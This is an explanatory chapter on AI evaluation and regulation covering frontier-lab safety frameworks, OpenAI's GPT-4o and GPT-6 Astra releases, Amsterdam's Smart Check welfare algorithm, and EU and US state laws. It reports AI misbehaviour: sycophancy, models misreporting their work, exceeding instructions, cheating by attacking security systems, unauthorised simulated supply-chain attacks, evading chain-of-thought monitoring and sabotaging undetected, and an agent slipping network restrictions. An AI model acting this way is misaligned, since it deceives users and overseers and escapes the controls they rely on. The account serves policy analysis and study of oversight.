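The new policy relies more on disclosure and internal approval. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain its reasons for going ahead, and it can use them to signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even while Anthropic itself continues. If those reasons include a model's low marginal risk, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of Anthropic's shareholders.

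The extra approval is sensible because the marginal risks of successive releases can add up. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, each slightly more dangerous than the other's last one. Each company can truthfully claim that its release added little risk, but after ten rounds the total risk may be much higher.

An independent third party must review a report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the published version. GovAI calls "highly capable" a very high bar. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust can also request an external review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also redacts its public safety roadmap, but shares the full text with its board, the trust and all full-time employees.

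The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rests mainly on trust, because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. The same is true of the other two frameworks. OpenAI's also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026. Some laws now require developers to publish their frameworks, but the companies still set their own thresholds.

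Developers can also withhold a model from outside testing. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month. Most leading developers, including Anthropic, had voluntarily given the institute pre-release access for about two years.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

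On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It could validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The company had run automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as checks for dangerous answers. It had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The results looked good, and users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers who had talked to it thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

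OpenAI weighed favourable test results against a vague complaint and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The results were accurate, but a user may prefer an answer that praises a bad business plan to one that points out its flaws, so flattery can improve the result of an A/B test. Training had a similar problem, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check.

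After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. Anyone with ChatGPT could confirm that the model flattered people, but outsiders couldn't check the A/B results or read what the testers had written, so the only account of how OpenAI decided to release the model is its own.

The safety framework had little to do with this, because a flattering chatbot crosses no threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such a chatbot can still affect a very large number of people within days.

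### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included information about those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

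Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both. In the browser test, opening a web page was enough to let the attack run commands on the computer. In the operating system test, Astra turned an ordinary user account into one with full control.

The published examples don't quite show that the Critical definition was met, because it refers to "many" well-protected systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate from a few demonstrations. This seems a reasonable way to judge a dangerous ability, since waiting for proof on many systems would delay the safeguards.

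Some of the safeguards came late. A Critical model is supposed to have adequate protection during development, but Astra already existed when OpenAI realised it might be Critical. Until that summer, the company hadn't monitored all training and use of models with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and isolated its research computers more strictly. From 7 August, it monitored every use of Astra with tools.

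OpenAI then had to address the danger of criminals using Astra and of Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for before it could release the model. To limit criminal use, it trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still get many answers if 8.5% of requests succeeded, so OpenAI also uses software to screen conversations and look for suspicious accounts.

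OpenAI also restricted the model's strongest functions. A small group of testers got access to advanced cybersecurity work first, and a programme for defenders was to follow. Ordinary users got a version that refuses such work. The company warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI based a test for unauthorised actions on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, whereas Astra never did.

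The UK's AI Security Institute got a different result in its simulations of supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out such an attack without authorisation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

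Both results can be correct. OpenAI counted attempts to cheat in one kind of situation, while the institute counted completed attacks in another. A more capable model may complete more attacks even if it attempts fewer. But a model that never tried to exceed its permissions would complete no attacks, so OpenAI's finding of zero attempts probably doesn't hold in all situations. The institute's result became public in late September, after the release.

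OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports another weakness. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Astra can control this text better than Sol could and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but some of the difference could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see.

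Outsiders could read the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, and compare the card's claims with Astra's behaviour. The makers of the software that Astra broke into can confirm the flaws once OpenAI reports them. Outsiders can't repeat the Hugging Face simulation without access to it, or verify that the internal safeguards work as described. No outside body had to agree that the remaining risk was low enough.

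### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at completing long tasks with little human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found two main problems. The model was more likely than its predecessor to misreport what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its instructions, for example by starting work without permission or trying to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

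The problems may have been a side effect of making the model more persistent. Developers want a model to keep trying when a task gets difficult, and according to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. But a persistent agent may also ignore access restrictions. If an employee asks it to update a spreadsheet it can't open, it might look for someone else's password, where a lazier agent would stop and ask.

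Like the GPT-4o decision, this one was about how the model behaved, and no capability threshold forced it. In 2025 OpenAI had released a model that did well on the company's main measures, despite doubts about the model's behaviour, but in 2026 it withheld one that was more capable and behaved worse. The change is consistent with OpenAI's promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, though two cases can't show that the promise caused it. OpenAI was also under far more public pressure in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and reports that its agents had got into government websites.

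OpenAI expects to use the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as a base for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI also plans to study what caused the model's problems.

Outsiders had no access to the model and could check very little. The press accounts describe the misbehaviour but not how often it occurred or what standard the model had to meet, so readers cannot tell from them whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse or only slightly worse than the model already on sale.

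OpenAI has since also described checks at earlier stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment for internal use, and protects against misuse and misbehaviour after release. Internal use needs its own check because employees can give an unreleased model access to the company's code and messages.

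### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applied for benefits at Amsterdam's welfare office, a caseworker decided whether the application looked wrong enough to send to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

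In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, but other facts can be linked to them. The model had also learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could have picked up the investigators' mistakes.

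#### Four ways to measure fairness

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the results of the algorithm's first version for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. An applicant counts as wrongly flagged if the application didn't need an investigation.

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
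| False positive share | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The same decisions by the same model were worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the fourth, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

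The measures give different results partly because the two groups differed in the data. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to need investigation. Those judgements could have been biased, in which case some of the "correct" answers used to test the model were wrong.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of being investigated for no reason evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate was more about efficiency.

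Making one error measure equal across groups can make another less equal. A group's false positive share is the share of its applicants who are flagged multiplied by its false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong. For Dutch applicants, 34.6% × 39.6% gives 13.7%. If the city had kept flagging 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants but reduced their false positive share to 13.7%, 25.8% of the flags against them would have been wrong, compared with 39.6% for Dutch applicants. The gap in false discovery rates would have grown from about 6 points to 14.

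When groups really differ in how often they need investigation, an imperfect model generally can't make every measure equal across them, so the city had to choose between measures. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model can sometimes improve several measures at once.

#### The correction

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

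The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

The team then corrected the model by reweighting the training data, in which each past case normally counts equally. The team gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had needed investigation, and more to those whose cases hadn't. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The model therefore learned a weaker link between facts associated with a non-Western nationality and the need for an investigation.

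The correction worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The correction also widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants, because the city hadn't tried to correct for parenthood.

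Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to detect.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it called for the project to stop. It argued that putting everyone through the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that a better fairness score wouldn't have answered.

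#### The live pilot

The city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the system's official Dutch entry in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July. An employee checked each flag before a full investigation began, and another made the final decision on benefits.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

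The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 suited the training data better than the real applicants. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher cut-off could have fixed the excess flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women. That is 22% more women than men, but random variation could fairly easily produce a gap of 22 people between groups of this size. A larger pilot would have given a clearer answer but exposed more people to needless investigations.

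#### The decision to stop

The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the system wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

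The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte. It then returned the screening to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that by doing so the city was also choosing to accept bias. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but repeatedly postponed it.

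Outsiders could check far more here than in OpenAI's cases. Journalists obtained the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals for eight demographic groups. Lighthouse Reports had to trust these totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Even so, the journalists found the problem with parents, which the city hadn't looked for.

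The public register is much less useful. Its entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims, made before the pilot, that the model is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and that it treats most groups more equally. Someone who read only the register wouldn't learn why the city stopped using Smart Check.

### Different reasons to stop

OpenAI and Amsterdam both stopped AI work because of test results, but they risked different losses. A developer earns money by releasing models and may lose customers if it waits. Safety measures are also expensive. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI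 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI has asked for shared rules partly for this reason. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, so that careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. Such rules could reduce the pressure to hurry, but they could also protect companies that are already ahead, so someone outside those companies would need to scrutinize the details.

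Alarming results can also benefit a developer. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that companies gain from tests suggesting that their models are frighteningly capable, because they also suggest that the product is powerful. The Critical rating showed security firms that Astra was unusually good at finding flaws. A finding that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work had no such appeal to customers, so withholding that model is better evidence that OpenAI will act against its commercial interest. The cost was limited, though, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

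Amsterdam had no competitor that would take its welfare applicants if it cancelled the project, and its caseworkers could continue as before. Cancelling meant giving up a projected saving, but for elected officials, another biased algorithm would have been a far greater political risk. The national government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the tax authorities, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

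This incentive does much more to reduce visible algorithmic bias than bias in general. The caseworkers' bias caused no comparable scandal, so the city had less reason to correct it. The incentive can also discourage testing, because an organisation that doesn't test has no embarrassing results to explain unless a journalist or court obtains the data. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

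A private deployer's incentives may be closer to OpenAI's than to Amsterdam's. A bank that uses a model to reject loan applications saves money on every decision, and the rejected applicants can't vote out its directors. The bank may still fear lawsuits or bad publicity, but only if applicants can find out how the model treated them.

Leicht also warns that people get used to ignoring tests if companies publish worrying results and then release the models anyway. He suggests attaching a clear recommendation to each evaluation, such as "don't release" or "release without limits", so that others can later compare the advice with what happened. Amsterdam did something similar when it required Smart Check to treat applicants without bias and outperform caseworkers in the pilot. When the model failed both requirements, the team could still ask for more time, but it couldn't claim that the pilot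 had succeeded.

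## How evaluation is written into law

Amsterdam's officials and OpenAI's managers mostly followed rules they had set for themselves and could have changed. A statute can remove some of that choice. Laws use evaluation in four ways. They can use a test result, or a rough substitute for one, to determine which companies and products they cover. They can require someone to test. They can require the tester to report the results to officials or the public. They can also ban the sale or use of untested products.

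One act often combines several of these requirements, and some are stricter than others. A developer that only has to publish its results can release the model right afterward, even if the results are alarming.

### Deciding who the law covers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold to the class.

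California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses training compute rather than a capability test to determine which models it covers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 have very similar definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

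A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply a model's parameter count by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one.

Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while a capability test needs a finished model and may miss some of what the model can do. But computation is a crude guide to danger. One problem is that neither law counts computation used after training, although the small model Qwen3-4B matched much larger ones when it had more computing power to answer with. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions, and its preamble states that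 smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

Who has to do what also depends on the type of harm. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Taiwanese romance scams, which had over 20,000 victims, wouldn't qualify because people ran them and the losses came from many separate thefts.

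### Duties to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

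So far the Commission has asked questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had described in GPT-6 Astra.

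In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups urge EU leaders to have the Commission use its stronger powers if necessary. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. This gap is serious because a developer that understated its training computation could avoid Article 55, and a regulator with no testers of its own might not notice.

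California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, sets thresholds and applies mitigations. If it skips a test that its framework promises, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The law thus makes the voluntary frameworks that companies already had partly binding.

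The company still decides what to promise. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that makes vague promises faces less legal risk than one that commits to specific tests with specific consequences, so the law may slightly discourage the precision that makes a framework useful.

### Duties to disclose

Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. Reporting on internal use is useful because an unreleased model can cause damage, as the Hugging Face attack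 showed.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Read literally, California's definition might not cover the Hugging Face attack, because there were no known deaths or injuries and nobody has reported a billion dollars of damage. The attack could still qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about both conditions.

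The reports go to officials rather than the public. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals each year. Secrecy makes sense for a report that describes how to break into something, but the law covers so few companies, all of them large, that useful detail may be hard to publish without revealing who was involved.

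New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. It also requires large developers to pay towards the cost of supervision and, in effect, to register, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of frontier developers (DLA Piper, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Large developers must then hire an independent auditor every year. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

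The Illinois auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the act and how good its internal controls are, which is different from testing the model. Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards only if a model can design a new pathogen entirely by itself. The company runs the promised test, finds that the model can't do this, and releases it. An auditor could correctly find that the company had followed its framework, even if the model would greatly help a trained biologist design one.

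### Tests as a condition of sale or use

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be evaluated before they enter the market. These include software for hiring, education, border control and essential services. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the process. The developer sets up a risk management process and puts the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The developer then registers the system, signs a declaration and can start selling. If the system changes substantially, it must be assessed again.

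For most high-risk systems outside biometrics, the developer can carry out this assessment itself. The system must pass before it can be sold, but the company selling it decides whether it has passed. An authority can challenge that decision later.

The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. From December 2027, certain deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. A public office in Amsterdam's position might have to consider how a system would affect parents and benefit recipients before piloting it. The Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026 and asked deployers to test it.

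Other countries have considered similar designs. In 2024 Australia's government proposed a risk-based approach in its interim response to a consultation. Fry reports that the government was considering extra duties for uses such as medical devices and access to jobs, but none for software that sorts parcels. According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment.

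A 2025 White House memo requires American federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems in realistic conditions before using them, as *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains. Agencies must also write an impact assessment, have an independent reviewer inside the agency look for gaps, and keep monitoring the system. Their contracts with suppliers mustn't prevent this. Private buyers have no such protection. *The Law of Evaluation* describes a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The seller removed the clause after last-minute negotiations.

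None of the three state laws makes the release of a frontier model conditional on a safety test. California came close in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach very light-touch.

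The table summarises the main duties. New York City's law on hiring tools, in the last row, is the oldest of them in practice.

| Law | Duty | Trigger | Tester | Recipient | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer; the Commission can test too | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover, and withdrawal |
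| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Pass a conformity assessment before sale | Use in a listed area | Usually the developer | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, and withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; disclose assessments | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developer | Public and Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
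| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's, plus registration | Similar to California's | Developer | Public and state officials | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California | Developer, then an outside auditor | Public, state agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit before use | Software that largely decides who is hired or promoted | Outside auditor | Public and job applicants | $500, then $1,500 |

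A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face these state penalties, whereas the maximum European fine rises with revenue. A developer with much at stake in a launch could treat one state fine as a cost of business, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, long enough for outsiders to check how it works. The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that ranks CVs, unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

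The audit's main result is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, it is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants for interviews:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
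| White men | 250 | 80 | 32.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 112 | 28.0% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 150 | 40 | 26.7% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 200 | 32 | 16.0% | 0.50 |

If the auditor compared only men and women, the selection rates would be 30% and 24%, and the women's ratio would be 0.80. The combined categories show that Black women do far worse than that. De Zwart warned of the same kind of hidden difference for migrant women in Amsterdam, and New York's law at least requires an auditor to look for it.

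American federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example can therefore publish the 0.50 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, and Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to calculate it for age or disability.

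Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. This can hide a large difference among the top scores. If 50 men and 50 women apply and 25 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those ten applicants, no woman gets an interview.

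Even compliance is hard to measure, let alone bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The employers without a report weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools. The law also covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company can conclude that its recruiters have enough discretion and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell this apart from a violation, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

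The city's own enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible department, which had relied largely on complaints. The department had received two about such tools in roughly two years, which isn't surprising because rejected applicants often don't know about the software. When auditors made test calls to the city's information line, 75% didn't reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

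These failures come more from particular choices in the law than from the idea of mandatory testing. A city could require every large employer to report whether it uses such a tool, which would distinguish employers without one from those hiding one. It could also let inspectors check a sample of the answers.

### How much evidence should come before a rule

Some people want proof of harm before legislators act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples from the American debate. California Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, an investor, argued for keeping existing rules until people understand the marginal risk of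 AI compared with other computer systems. A group of 17 researchers took the milder position that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence about the risks.

There are good reasons for this caution. Rules cost money, favour companies that can afford lawyers and are hard to repeal. Early fears can also be wrong or premature. For example, the RAND study was evidence against restricting the models of 2023 on the grounds that they might help plan biological attacks, because access to a model mattered less in the study than participants' own expertise.

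Casper and colleagues reply that requiring too much evidence before regulating blocks the rules that would produce that evidence. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers in documents that a court could obtain. A legislature that waits for evidence may therefore be waiting for companies to investigate themselves and publish the results voluntarily.

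The available evidence is also a biased sample of what could go wrong. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and events that have never happened leave no data. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Its record looked good until then, although engineers had reasons to worry.

To get out of this circle, Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers can do, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model. A process rule governs how they do it, such as a requirement to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels, because they produce information. A crude trigger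 such as the amount of training computation also does less harm in a process rule, because a company covered by mistake mainly faces some unnecessary paperwork.

This is a persuasive answer to anyone who opposes all new rules for lack of evidence, but it doesn't really contradict the 17 researchers, who were worried about highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues criticise that group because its article didn't disclose five members' industry ties, and they compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but a bad motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and many people with no financial interest also want evidence before a ban.

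Casper and colleagues are also too confident that process rules have almost no downside. Local Law 144, a process rule, produced 18 visible audits from 391 employers. A weak process rule can do harm if legislators believe they have dealt with the problem, or if applicants assume somebody has checked the software. Process rules need inspection and penalties to produce good evidence, which makes them more expensive.

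Companies also worry that the information will lead to stricter laws or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter laws would follow only if legislators found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This seems right, but the risk of lawsuits is harder to dismiss because it gives companies a reason to write their assessments as blandly as they can.

SB 53 tries to satisfy sceptics by banning no model, and Casper's camp by requiring reports that could justify stronger rules later. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the "evidence dilemma" behind the law. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may expose society to serious risks. The state lets companies design their own risk management, on the grounds that they have most of the expertise,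 but makes them disclose what they find. Public bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

The parts of this design that rely on trusting developers are more developed than the parts that verify what developers say. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test a model or inspect a company's computers. Officials have to rely on the developer's own summaries, the ban on materially false statements, and employees who report problems under the act's whistleblower protections. The Carnegie report says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. Illinois' audits add some verification, but they check compliance. Casper and colleagues list a full independent assessment of a model's risks as a separate item among 15 process rules, and in February 2025 they found that none of the seven jurisdictions they compared had fully adopted it.

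### Risk categories and protected interests

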